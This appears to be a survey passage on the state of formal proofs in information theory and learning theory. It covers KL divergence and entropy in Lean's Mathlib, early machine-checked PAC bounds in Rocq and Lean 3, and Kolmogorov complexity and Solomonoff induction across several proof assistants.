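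Luccioli's Lean definition accepts any real function $f$ and assumes convexity only in the lemmas that need it. It returns $\infty$ whenever the integral does not exist, which avoids expressions such as $\infty-\infty$. He kept the values of $f$ real because Mathlib's Bochner integral cannot handle infinite ones. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) instead requires $f$ to be nonnegative, so the divergence is immediately nonnegative too. This excludes $x\log x$, which is negative between 0 and 1, but allows Mathlib's corrected function.

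### From Shannon's theorems to lossy compression

Claude Shannon's source coding theorem gives entropy its practical meaning. For large $n$, a record of $n$ tosses of the 90% coin can be compressed to about $0.469n$ bits with a small chance of error, but no further. The proof uses typical sequences, each with probability close to $2^{-nH}$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. There are about $2^{nH}$ of them, and together they have almost all the probability. His channel coding theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably.

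*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Affeldt, Hagiwara and Senizergues formalized Shannon's coding theorems in Rocq (then Coq), and that their work became part of the infotheo library. Mhamdi, Hasan and Tahar formalized entropy measures in HOL. I found no Lean proof of the coding theorems, so their grade is "in another system only".

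Isabelle's distribution includes an information theory file by Hölzl and Heller, *HOL/Probability/Information.thy*. It defines an "information space" as a probability space with a logarithm base $b>1$, so users can choose between nats and bits. The first lemmas in *Theory Information* deal with logarithms outside their usual domain. For example, the rule $\log(AB)=\log|A|+\log|B|$ applies only if $AB>0$, and the lemma gives a separate value otherwise.

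Entropy came to Lean through combinatorics. The PFR conjecture, which Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved, states that a small number of shifted copies of a subgroup can cover any set of vectors whose pairwise sums produce few new vectors. The proof measures closeness with the Ruzsa distance, which for independent $X$ and $Y$ is $H(X-Y)-H(X)/2-H(Y)/2$, so Tao and his collaborators wrote entropy files for their Lean project, with mutual information for up to three variables. Degenne contributed a conditional entropy for kernels, the average of $H(\kappa(x))$ over $x$, and found that proofs became clearer when he proved properties for kernels first and then applied them to random variables.

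Degenne and Luccioli also started *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, a stand-alone project on how well any test can tell two distributions apart. Mathlib's definition of KL divergence comes from this project. In October 2025 Degenne reported that Mathlib had only a few properties of KL divergence, and that nobody had yet proposed adding entropy or the other divergences.

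Yan and colleagues use Mathlib's definition for rate–distortion theory, the study of how many bits are needed when the copy may differ from the original. In one of their examples, a source emits 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Reproducing a 0 as 1 counts as a distortion of 2, and reproducing a 1 as 0 counts as a distortion of 3. A decoder that always outputs 1 has an average distortion of 0.6 and needs no bits. For a lower distortion $D$, the necessary rate is the smallest mutual information between original and copy over all random copying rules with expected distortion at most $D$. Yan and colleagues proved both directions of this theorem in Lean for finite alphabets. A textbook definition requires a limit of average distortions, which may not exist, so they used the limit superior instead.

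### Coverage of the four theorems

Mathlib's file *Chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence* proves Degenne's version of the chain rule and lists the textbook version, which averages over $x$, as still to do.

A stand-alone package contains the data-processing inequality, but its proof may be incomplete. Luccioli describes three proofs. The first has weak assumptions but covers only deterministic processing, the second covers Markov kernels on well-behaved spaces, and the third uses a link with hypothesis testing to cover Markov kernels more generally. In 2024 the project still had a `sorry` in place of an integration-by-parts formula, and Luccioli acknowledged that this left some uncertainty about the final results. Degenne called the proof of the inequality a highlight of the project in October 2025, but the project's undated package page marks it as in progress. Users can check any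 given version with `#print axioms`.

Mathlib's chain rule file already contains part of a proof of the data processing inequality for KL divergence. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ pass through the same kernel, the divergence between the joint distributions of input and output equals $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu)$. The remaining step is to show that discarding the input cannot increase the divergence. Where the disintegration theorem applies, the user can swap input and output and apply the chain rule again, which shows that the joint divergence equals the divergence between the output distributions plus a nonnegative term.

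Two stand-alone packages cover Pinsker's inequality. The blueprint of zetesis-puremath starts with two-outcome distributions, for which $2(p-q)^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities they give to the same outcome. It then shows that for any event $A$, the divergence between the two-outcome distributions that $P$ and $Q$ induce on $A$ and its complement is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$. Choosing $A$ to make $P(A)-Q(A)$ as large as possible gives the general inequality.

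The other package, Atlas, states the same bound, but the argument in its documentation proves only $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The argument defines $B=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$, or the corresponding integral, and combines $\mathrm{KL}\ge 2-2B$ with $B^2\le 1-\mathrm{TV}^2$ and $2-2\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}\ge\mathrm{TV}^2$. Anyone who imports the theorem should check which constant its formal statement has.

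No formal proof of the Donsker–Varadhan formula turned up under that name. FormalSLT, a stand-alone library for learning theory, has "change-of-measure tools" for its PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the risk of randomized predictors, and these tools may include a version of it. The half that such bounds need follows from Gibbs' inequality. Let $Q_g$ be the distribution whose density relative to $Q$ is $e^g/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^g]$. When $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is finite,

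$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q_g)=\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^g],$$

and since $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q_g)\ge 0$, the right side is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$. When $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is infinite, there is nothing to prove, unless the definition replaces infinity with 0, in which case the inequality can fail.

Degenne was still moving results into Mathlib in late 2025, so the library may now have its own versions of the last three theorems.

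### Why Lean has several entropies

Mathlib had a definition of KL divergence before it had one of Shannon entropy, so each project that needed entropy wrote its own. The PFR project defines entropy for measures and random variables, while Yan and colleagues use Mathlib's type of probability mass functions. Both definitions are finite sums with the same value, but sharing lemmas between them requires a proof that they are equal. In January 2026 a user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) was still unsure which approach was preferred in Mathlib.

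Other definitions share only the name. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, define the entropy of a function $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f)=\mathbb{E}[f\log f]-\mathbb{E}[f]\log\mathbb{E}[f],$$

which they need for an inequality about Gaussian variables. If $f$ is the density of $Q$ relative to the fair coin $P$, with values 1.8 and 0.2, then $\mathrm{Ent}(f)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, or 0.368, whereas the Shannon entropy of $Q$ is 0.325. The first grows as $Q$ becomes more biased and the second shrinks. Learning theory also has "metric entropy", the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover a set, which involves no probability distribution.

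AI systems can add to the duplication. Yan and colleagues list several recent information-theoretic results with AI-assisted Lean proofs and find these proofs hard to reuse. They write that current models typically start from scratch and produce another long proof.

KL divergence is better supported because newer projects can build on Mathlib's definition. For example, CommunicationComplexity's *KL Divergence* file proves that on a finite space `klDiv` equals the usual sum, or $\infty$ if some outcome has probability 0 under the second distribution but not under the first. Users can then calculate with finite sums and still apply Mathlib's general chain rule.

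## The first machine-checked learning bounds, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 two groups released machine-checked bounds on how well a learned rule does on new data. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) uses Rocq, then called Coq, to prove a bound for any finite hypothesis class. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) uses Lean 3 to prove that decision stumps, an infinite class, are PAC learnable. An overview by Sonoda and colleagues lists no earlier formal proof of a generalization bound. Earlier work dealt with other properties of learning systems. In 2017, for example, Selsam, Liang and Dill used Lean to check that the random gradients in their training method are correct on average.

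### Finite classes in Rocq

If a neural network stores its parameters in a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many networks it can become. Let $A_D(h)$ be the accuracy of network $h$ on the distribution $D$ and $A_S(h)$ its accuracy on a sample of $m$ examples. For a network chosen before anyone sees the sample, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded variables strays from its expectation, gives

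$$\Pr[A_S(h) > A_D(h)+\varepsilon] \leq e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

Training picks a network $h_S$ by looking at the sample, so the inequality does not apply to $h_S$ directly. But if $h_S$ has a gap above $\varepsilon$, then at least one network in the class $H$ has such a gap. Adding the probabilities for all networks in $H$ (the union bound), as in the earlier proof for finite classes, gives

$$\Pr[A_S(h_S) > A_D(h_S)+\varepsilon] \leq \sum_{h\in H} e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m} = |H|\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

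Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the gap that the user has to allow for:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The argument does not assume that $H$ contains a perfect hypothesis or that training works in any particular way. In Rocq, training is an arbitrary function from samples to parameters, so Bagnall and Stewart could train their networks in the machine learning library TensorFlow and import the results. This generality means that the theorem only bounds the gap, so a training method that produces a useless network still satisfies it.

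Bagnall and Stewart tested the bound on EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, and they trained it on 240,000 images and kept 40,000 for testing. One version stored each weight in 2 bits. With four 16-bit numbers for rescaling the weights, this comes to

$$2\cdot(784\cdot 10 + 10\cdot 10) + 4\cdot 16 = 15{,}944 \text{ bits},$$

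so $|H| = 2^{15944}$ and $\ln|H| \approx 11{,}052$. They chose $\delta = 10^{-9}$, which adds 21 to the numerator, and $\varepsilon$ is then $\sqrt{11{,}073/480{,}000} \approx 0.152$. The network got 92.5% of the training images right, which guarantees a true accuracy of about 77%.

| Weights | Bits in total | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guarantee from training data | Guarantee from test data |
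|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate but has a much weaker guarantee from training data, because it comes from a far larger class. It would need about 1.9 million training images to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.152. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality without the union bound, which is valid because the network was fixed before it was evaluated on the test images. The gap is then 0.016 for both networks. The test-set bound is therefore the better choice when a test set can be spared. Bagnall and Stewart recommend the training-data bound when data is scarce and the class is very small.

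Their proof assumes Gibbs' inequality and Pinsker's inequality as axioms, along with the basic operations on vectors and floating-point numbers. The paper describes Pinsker's inequality as bounding KL divergence by a function of total variation distance, which is correct only if the bound is a lower bound, so the axiom's statement in the Rocq file is worth checking. The theorem also assumes that the true accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1. The accuracies in the table come from running the networks with an unverified script.

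Finally, the proof covers only discrete distributions. Bagnall and Stewart compute the probability of a bad outcome as a sum over all possible training sets. This works for images stored as floating-point numbers and avoids every question about measurable sets, but it excludes quantities that can take any real value.

### Learning a threshold

Tassarotti and colleagues treated that case for decision stumps, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. A decision stump labels a number 1 if it is at most some threshold and 0 otherwise. In their example, a patient has a disease exactly when the level of some protein in the blood is at most an unknown threshold $t$. A scientist has the levels $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of $N$ patients, drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$ on $[0,\infty)$, and knows which patients are ill.

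The learning rule returns the largest level with label 1, or 0 if there is none. If $t=6$ and the sample is 2, 5, 9, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and the estimate $\hat t$ is 5. The proof that this rule works has four steps:

1. Every level with label 1 is at most $t$, so $\hat t \leq t$. The rule therefore errs only on levels in $(\hat t, t]$, and its error is $\mu(\hat t,t]$, the probability of that interval.
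2. If $\mu(0,t] \leq \varepsilon$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every sample.
3. Otherwise, choose a point $\theta$ with $\mu[\theta,t] \geq \varepsilon$ and $\mu(\theta,t] \leq \varepsilon$. If some example is in $[\theta,t]$, it has label 1, so $\hat t \geq \theta$ and the error is at most $\mu(\theta,t] \leq \varepsilon$.
4. A single example misses $[\theta,t]$ with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so all $N$ miss it with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most $\delta$ once $N \geq \ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$.

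For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last expression is 89.8, so 90 patients suffice. That is fewer than the 231 examples needed for 1,000 arbitrary hypotheses at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, even though there are infinitely many thresholds, for which the union bound would give no finite sample size.

The paper's statement in words is off by one. It requires $n \geq \ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon) - 1$ for $n$ examples, which would allow 89 patients and a failure probability of up to 1.04%. The Lean theorem has the same formula but is correct, because the type `vec A n` in the paper's code holds $n+1$ values.

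### The mistake in the textbooks

Two well-known textbooks, one by Kearns and Vazirani and the other by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, go wrong at step 3 in proving the analogous result for rectangles in the plane. Both proofs shift an edge of a rectangle until the enclosed probability is exactly $\varepsilon/4$. The corresponding step for stumps is to choose $\theta$ with $\mu[\theta,t] = \varepsilon$.

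There may be no such $\theta$. Suppose half of all patients have a level of 1, the other half have a level of 3, and $t=2$. Then $\mu[\theta,2]$ is 1/2 for $\theta \leq 1$ and 0 for larger $\theta$, so no such $\theta$ exists for $\varepsilon = 1/4$. Tassarotti and colleagues give a similar counterexample. The textbook argument works for distributions without such jumps, but PAC learnability requires a bound for every distribution.

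The repair is to define

$$\theta = \sup\{d : \mu[d,t] \geq \varepsilon\}.$$

In the example, $\theta = 1$, and the values $\mu[1,2] = 1/2$ and $\mu(1,2] = 0$ lie on either side of $1/4$. In general, take points $d_1 \leq d_2 \leq \dots$ that converge to $\theta$ and satisfy $\mu[d_i,t] \geq \varepsilon$. The intervals $[d_i,t]$ shrink to $[\theta,t]$, and the measure of a shrinking sequence of sets converges to the measure of their intersection, so $\mu[\theta,t] \geq \varepsilon$. A similar argument with intervals that grow to $(\theta,t]$ gives the other inequality.

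The theorem was never in doubt. The 1989 paper that first proved the result for rectangles defines the region correctly, as does a third textbook, by Mohri and co-authors, and the two faulty books later derive the result from general theorems. But neither correct source proves that the region has the required properties. Mohri and co-authors say this is "not hard to see". Tassarotti and colleagues, however, found proving it the hardest part of the formalization.

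### Is the learner measurable?

These books also largely omit the separate question of whether the set of samples on which the learner does well is measurable. It may not be if the learner is strange. For example, let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let $t=1$, and let $V$ be a non-measurable subset of $[0,1]$. A learner that returns 1 if the first example is in $V$ and 0 otherwise has error 0 or 1, and the set of samples on which it does well has no probability.

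The error of the learned hypothesis is a measurable function of the sample if the error is a measurable function of the hypothesis and the hypothesis is a measurable function of the sample. Both conditions require a σ-algebra on the hypotheses. The hypotheses are functions, and no general construction gives a σ-algebra on all functions between two spaces that makes evaluating a function at a point measurable. Tassarotti and colleagues avoided this problem by having the learner return the number $\hat t$ instead of a classifier, since the real numbers have a standard σ-algebra.

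For $h \leq t$, the error is then $\mu[0,t] - \mu[0,h]$, and for $h > t$ it is $\mu[0,h] - \mu[0,t]$. Since $\mu[0,h]$ never decreases as $h$ grows, it is a measurable function of $h$, though Mathlib then lacked the standard fact that nondecreasing functions are measurable. The learner is measurable because it takes the maximum of several numbers, which is a continuous function of them. But vectors of numbers have two natural σ-algebras, one derived from the open sets and one from products of measurable sets, and the Lean proof has to specify which it uses. The two agree for real numbers but not for all spaces.

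Proofs of measurability make up about a quarter of the development. They matter especially because the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of success, and this bound guarantees little if the set of good samples is not measurable.

### Keeping the algorithm apart from the probability

To stop these details from spreading through the proof, Tassarotti and colleagues used the Giry monad, a way of building random procedures out of simple ones. It has two operations. The first, `ret x`, is the distribution that always returns $x$. The second, `bind μ f`, draws $x$ from $\mu$ and continues with the distribution $f(x)$, so the probability of an event $A$ is

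$$(\mathrm{bind}\;\mu\;f)(A) = \int f(x)(A)\,d\mu(x).$$

If today's weather is good with probability $0.5$ and $f$ is Degenne's weather kernel, `bind` gives a probability of $0.5\cdot 0.8 + 0.5\cdot 0.4 = 0.6$ that tomorrow's weather is good.

The training procedure draws a sample, labels it and applies the learner. Only the drawing is random. The learner is an ordinary Lean function from a list of labelled numbers to a number, so a user can reason about it without mentioning probability. The proof needs only that the learner's result is at most $t$ and at least as large as every example with label 1, and both facts are easy to prove. Any other measurable learner with these properties has the same guarantee. A learner that returns the midpoint between the largest example labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0 lacks the first property, because the midpoint may be above $t$.

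The usual laws for `bind` and `ret` hold only for measurable functions. In a Lean forum discussion about what Mathlib offered for random variables (Stark 2020, *probability*), Vajjha explained that the Giry monad cannot handle programs that take functions as inputs, again because function types lack a suitable σ-algebra. Returning a threshold works for stumps because a single number determines each classifier, but a more complicated class needs its own parametrization.

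### Google's formal-ml

After the stump proof came out, Martin Zinkevich, a machine learning researcher at Google, published formal-ml, a much larger Lean 3 library. A 2022 exchange in the Zulip Chat Archive confirms that it is unrelated to IBM's FormalML, a Rocq library on which Vajjha worked. In the thread *Radon-Nikodym Theorem*, Zinkevich (2020) told Mathlib's developers that he wanted to formalize the foundations of machine learning theory. He had already proved the Radon-Nikodym theorem, which gives the density of one measure relative to another. According to Tassarotti and colleagues, his library also contains theorems about the PAC learnability of finite classes. These theorems do not cover decision stumps.

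The formal-ml library seems not to have reached its goal. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a later Lean 4 project on the same subject, describes it as the only earlier attempt at PAC learning theory with VC dimension and reports that it was left incomplete with one `sorry`. No independent account of the gap turned up. A single `sorry` affects only the theorems that depend on it, so the results on finite classes may be complete.

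Zinkevich wanted to move his work into Mathlib and began with small pieces. In October 2020 he finished a contribution on integrals with respect to a density, which had shrunk to a dozen lines. Much of the rest was unsuitable as it stood. Patrick Massot, a Mathlib developer, saw thousands of lines proving lemmas that were already in Lean's libraries.

In *Probability theory*, Kytölä (2021) welcomed the idea of bringing much of formal-ml into Mathlib, and Hunter Monroe, who was learning Lean, took on the job. The library had over 33,000 lines and no longer compiled without changes. Monroe commented out a few difficult parts to get it working, then started to update it to the current Mathlib and remove duplicates. By June he had made partial progress. One obstacle was formal-ml's own type for events, which had measurability built in. Sébastien Gouëzel objected that Mathlib would need new versions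 of its lemmas about sets and measures for this type, and that the type would be awkward for martingales, which involve several σ-algebras at once.

### Whether the code still works

A Lean 4 project cannot import either of the Lean 3 developments, because Lean 4 does not read Lean 3 files. Mathlib moved to Lean 4 in 2023, so someone would have to translate the code and adapt it to years of changes in Mathlib. The stump proof had problems well before that. *Lean, machine learning, and internships* (Tristan, 2019) announced the proof, and six months later, in May 2020, Vajjha said that its probability library no longer worked with the current Mathlib. Massot urged him to submit it, warning that all Lean code outside Mathlib was "doomed to bit rot". Alex Best updated most of it later that month, but still in Lean 3.

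The Rocq code is also old. According to a copy of its repository page, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), the software behind Bagnall and Stewart's paper, requires Coq 8.8 and last changed in March 2021.

The decision-stump theorem therefore counts as "in a stand-alone package", but using it requires Lean 3 and an old Mathlib. Proving it again in Lean 4 would take less work than the original proof, since Mathlib now has the finite product measures that Vajjha had to construct himself. The result could also follow from the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, which covers stumps because they have VC dimension 1, provided that the formal version settles which learners and classes are measurable. Tassarotti and colleagues considered this more general theory beyond the scope of their project and named it, along with agnostic learning, as the next step. Tristan's list of next steps included Hoeffding's inequality,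 which Bagnall and Stewart had already proved in Rocq for discrete distributions.

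## Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, up to 2026

Bagnall and Stewart's bound counts every network in a class equally, regardless of its complexity. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting sequences, weights each hypothesis according to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A stand-alone Lean package has covered the basic theory of Kolmogorov complexity since February 2026 and now includes results on Solomonoff induction. Searches turned up no formal definition of AIXI, the agent built on Solomonoff induction, in any proof assistant.

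### Plain complexity and the choice of machine

Let a machine be a partial computable function $V$ from binary strings to binary strings. If $V(p)=x$, then $p$ is a program for $x$. The plain complexity of $x$ is the length of its shortest program,

$$C_V(x)=\min\{|p| : V(p)=x\},$$

or infinity if it has none. The value depends on $V$, but the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. It states that there is a machine $U$ such that, for every machine $V$, some constant $c$ satisfies $C_U(x)\le C_V(x)+c$ for all $x$. To prove it, number the machines $V_0,V_1,\dots$ and let $U$, on an input of $i$ ones, a zero and a string $p$, run $V_i$ on $p$. A program for $V_i$ then becomes a program for $U$ that is $i+1$ bits longer. Any $U$ with this property is called optimal.

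Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in a report of November 1960, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, and Andrei Kolmogorov gave his definition in 1965. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, ask whether people could ever agree on one machine. The theorem does not help them choose, because for any string $x$ there is an optimal machine that gives $x$ complexity 0. This machine prints $x$ on the empty input, and on a zero followed by $p$ it runs the optimal machine $U$ on $p$. A claim about the complexity of a single string therefore has no content until someone fixes the machine.

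### Two basic theorems

Most strings have no short description. There are $1+2+\dots+2^{n-11}=2^{n-10}-1$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, fewer than one in 1,024 of them has complexity below $n-10$. By the same count, at least one string of every length $n$ has complexity $n$ or more. Such strings are called random or incompressible.

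No program can compute $C_U$. The proof follows Berry's paradox, in which "the least number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words names" is itself a phrase of twelve words. Suppose that a program computes $C_U$. Then another program can take a number $m$, go through all strings in order and print the first one, $f(m)$, with complexity at least $m$. To describe $f(m)$, it is enough to give this program, whose length does not depend on $m$, and the binary digits of $m$. Hence, for some constant $c$,

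$$m\le C_U(f(m))\le \log_2 m+c.$$

This is false for large $m$. If $c$ were 1,000, then $m=1{,}100$ would give a contradiction, because the right side would be about 1,010.

A similar argument gives Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Suppose that, for every $m$, a sound theory proved "$x$ has complexity at least $m$" for some string $x$. A program could search the theory's proofs for one with a given $m$ and print the corresponding $x$. This would describe $x$ in about $\log_2 m$ bits, a contradiction for large $m$. So each such theory has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string, although almost all strings have complexity above that limit.

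### Prefix complexity and Solomonoff's prior

Prefix complexity, written $K$, is defined in the same way, but only for machines on which no halting program is the beginning of another. For such a machine, Kraft's inequality states that

$$\sum_{p\text{ halts}}2^{-|p|}\le 1.$$

Each program $p$ corresponds to the interval of numbers in $[0,1)$ whose binary digits start with $p$. This interval has length $2^{-|p|}$, and the intervals of different programs do not overlap, so their total length is at most 1. Counting only the shortest program for each string gives $\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}\le 1$, so the numbers $2^{-K(x)}$ can serve as weights in a prior. Plain complexity does not allow this. A machine that copies its input gives $C_U(x)\le|x|+c$, so the $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ contribute at least $2^{-c}$ to $\sum_x 2^{-C_U(x)}$, and the sum is infinite.

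In exchange, a program has to mark where it ends. One way to do this is to put as many ones in front of a string as it has bits, followed by a zero, which turns 1,000 bits into 2,001. Encoding only the length this way and then appending the string itself takes 1,019 bits.

Solomonoff's prior applies to sequences of unlimited length. Let a universal machine read fair coin tosses as its program and print bits that it can never erase, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. After seeing $x$, Solomonoff induction predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$. The machine may print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. A function with this kind of loss is called a semimeasure. Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals the mixture

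$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

over all semimeasures $\nu$ that a program can approximate from below, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of such a program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this combination of algorithmic information theory and Bayesian reasoning is the right formal account of induction.

The main theorem bounds the total error. Suppose the sequence comes from a computable distribution $\mu$. The mixture contains $\mu$, so $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every $x$. The expected value of $\log(\mu(x)/\xi(x))$, the KL divergence for the bits seen so far, is therefore at most $K(\mu)\log 2$, however many bits there are. The chain rule splits this divergence into one term for each bit, and a version of Pinsker's inequality for semimeasures shows that each term is at least the expected squared error $s_t$ of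 the predicted probabilities. The online post *proof idea slt to ait* gives the result as

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty \mathbb{E}[s_t]\le K(\mu)\log 2.$$

If $\mu$ has a description of 100 bits, the total is at most 69.3. The predicted probability of a 1 is then wrong by more than 0.1 on an average of fewer than 7,000 steps of an infinite sequence.

### Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq

The oldest formal result in this area is the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, which Calude and Hay (2009) proved in Isabelle for use in *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random*. The theorem concerns requests that arrive one at a time, each for a program of length $n_i$ that outputs the string $y_i$. If $\sum_i 2^{-n_i}\le 1$, some prefix-free machine meets them all, even though each program must be assigned before the later requests are known.

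Their algorithm keeps a set of free strings, which initially contains only the empty string. For a request of length $n$, it takes the longest free string that has at most $n$ bits, extends it with zeros to length $n$ and returns the unused branches to the set. If the lengths 2, 3 and 1 arrive in that order, it assigns 00, which leaves 01 and 1 free, then 010, which leaves 011 and 1, and finally 1. If it had used the shortest free string for the second request, it would have assigned 100 and left no string of length 1, although the sum $2^{-2} + 2^{-3} + 2^{-1}$ is only 7/8.

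The proof that the algorithm never gets stuck depends on the free strings having different lengths. If all of them were longer than $n$, their intervals would add up to less than $2^{-n}$, so the request would have exceeded the limit. Isabelle checked that the assigned strings have the right lengths, that none is the beginning of another, and that later requests leave earlier assignments unchanged. These statements are about finite lists of lengths, and the step from the lists to a computable machine was proved only on paper. Calude and Hay report that formalizing the theorem exposed a mistake in their algorithm, but they don't say what it was.

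The theorem gives a way to turn probabilities into short programs. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a prefix-free universal machine, given coin tosses, halts with output $x$. A program can approximate $m(x)$ from below, and each time the approximation first passes some $2^{-k}$, it can request a program of length $k+1$ for $x$. The requests for $x$ add up to less than $m(x)$, so the total over all $x$ stays below 1, and the shortest program requested for $x$ has length at most $-\log_2 m(x)+2$. This proves the harder direction of the coding theorem, which states that $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 m(x)$ up to a constant.

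Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish published the first formal definition of Kolmogorov complexity in 2021, in HOL4. Their stated goal was to formalize theorems about intelligent agents, including AIXI. They built on Norrish's lambda-calculus library and proved the invariance theorem, uncomputability, Kraft's inequality in both directions and several inequalities for plain and prefix complexity. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the work as a chapter.

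The development has about 5,800 lines. The definitions and the invariance theorem take 254 lines, and uncomputability takes 528, about a third of which show that the length of a number's binary code behaves like a logarithm. Kraft's inequality takes 2,031. To prove the converse, Catt and Norrish placed codes in a binary tree and kept the open branches at different depths, the same idea as in the Isabelle proof. They did not prove the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, which adds that a program can carry out this construction for an infinite list of lengths.

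Some of the HOL4 statements are weaker than their names suggest. Describing a pair by two programs requires marking where one ends, which for plain complexity normally adds a logarithmic term to the bound. The HOL4 bound on $C(x,y)$ has an extra term of twice the length of one of the strings. Catt and Norrish left the sharper results for prefix complexity to future work. Their theorem about the prior gives a bound, for every $n$, on the sum over all halting programs shorter than $n$, so a user still has to select one shortest program for each string to get $\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}\le 1$. They also left Solomonoff's distribution for later, along with a proof that a program can approximate $K$ from above.

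The Rocq work started as a student project, Lauermann's *The Kolmogorov-random numbers in synthetic computability theory* (2021), which used the synthetic approach and coded strings as numbers. Forster and colleagues developed this into a proof that the nonrandom numbers form a simple set. A set is simple if a program can list its members and its complement is infinite but has no infinite subset that a program can list.

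The last property is proved by contradiction. If a program listed infinitely many random numbers, then for any $m$ one could search the list for a number at least $m$ bits long. Its complexity would also be at least $m$, which leads to the contradiction from Berry's paradox. Undecidability follows, because a program that decided which numbers are random could also list them. Because the set of nonrandom numbers is simple, no computable function reduces the halting problem to it, so the method used in the Rocq library of undecidability proofs does not work here.

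Forster and colleagues started from an abstract definition of complexity and then applied their results to several definitions from the literature. They also removed Markov's principle, which says that a computation that cannot run forever must halt, to make the final proofs fully constructive. The proofs assume that all functions are computable, so a Lean user can reuse the ideas but not the framework.

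### Milovanov's Lean package

Work on the subject started late in Lean. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen had used Lean to check results on a distance between sets. In November 2021 he wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that formalizing a related distance, based on Kolmogorov complexity, would first require formalizing Kolmogorov complexity itself. He did not think anyone had done so, though Catt and Norrish's paper had already appeared.

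The gap closed on 23 February 2026, when *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, 2026) announced a Lean package based on Mathlib's partial recursive functions. It contained the invariance theorem, the basic upper bounds, the existence of incompressible strings and the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity. By June, the package's description, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, also listed prefix complexity, semimeasures, and lemmas on mixtures and domination (an example of domination is the inequality $\xi\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu$). Milovanov had still not claimed a finished coding theorem.

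The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, covers much more:

- selected results from a textbook by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin on plain, prefix and monotone complexity (the last uses machines that never erase output), randomness and Shannon entropy;
- algorithmic statistics, which studies how well a simple model can explain a string;
- Chaitin's incompleteness theorem and results in the style of Kritchman and Raz, who derived Gödel's second theorem from it;
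- several recent research results, including a theorem of Milovanov's own from 2026.

The incompleteness results, like Popescu and Traytel's framework, assume an abstract formal system instead of covering Peano arithmetic directly.

Three entries concern Solomonoff's theory directly: Solomonoff induction, the prediction of selected bits, and a negative answer to a question of Shen's about the a priori probability of a prefix. The description of Solomonoff induction gives no error bound, so anyone who needs the $K(\mu)\log 2$ bound would have to check the Lean statement for it. Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior both have the grade "in a stand-alone package".

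For a related method, the description is more precise. Given the bits $x$ seen so far, Milovanov's predictor chooses the computable distribution $Q$ with the smallest value of

$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

and uses $Q$ to predict the next bit. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with $Q$, and the first is a penalty for complicated distributions. Suppose that a fair coin has complexity 10 and a coin with 90% heads has complexity 20, and that about 90% of the tosses come up heads. After $n$ tosses, the scores are $30+n$ and about $60+0.469n$, so the predictor prefers the biased coin from about the 57th toss. The package contains proofs that, for every computable source, the predictions approach the true probabilities on every random sequence from that source, and that the sum of squared errors is finite both on each such sequence and in expectation.

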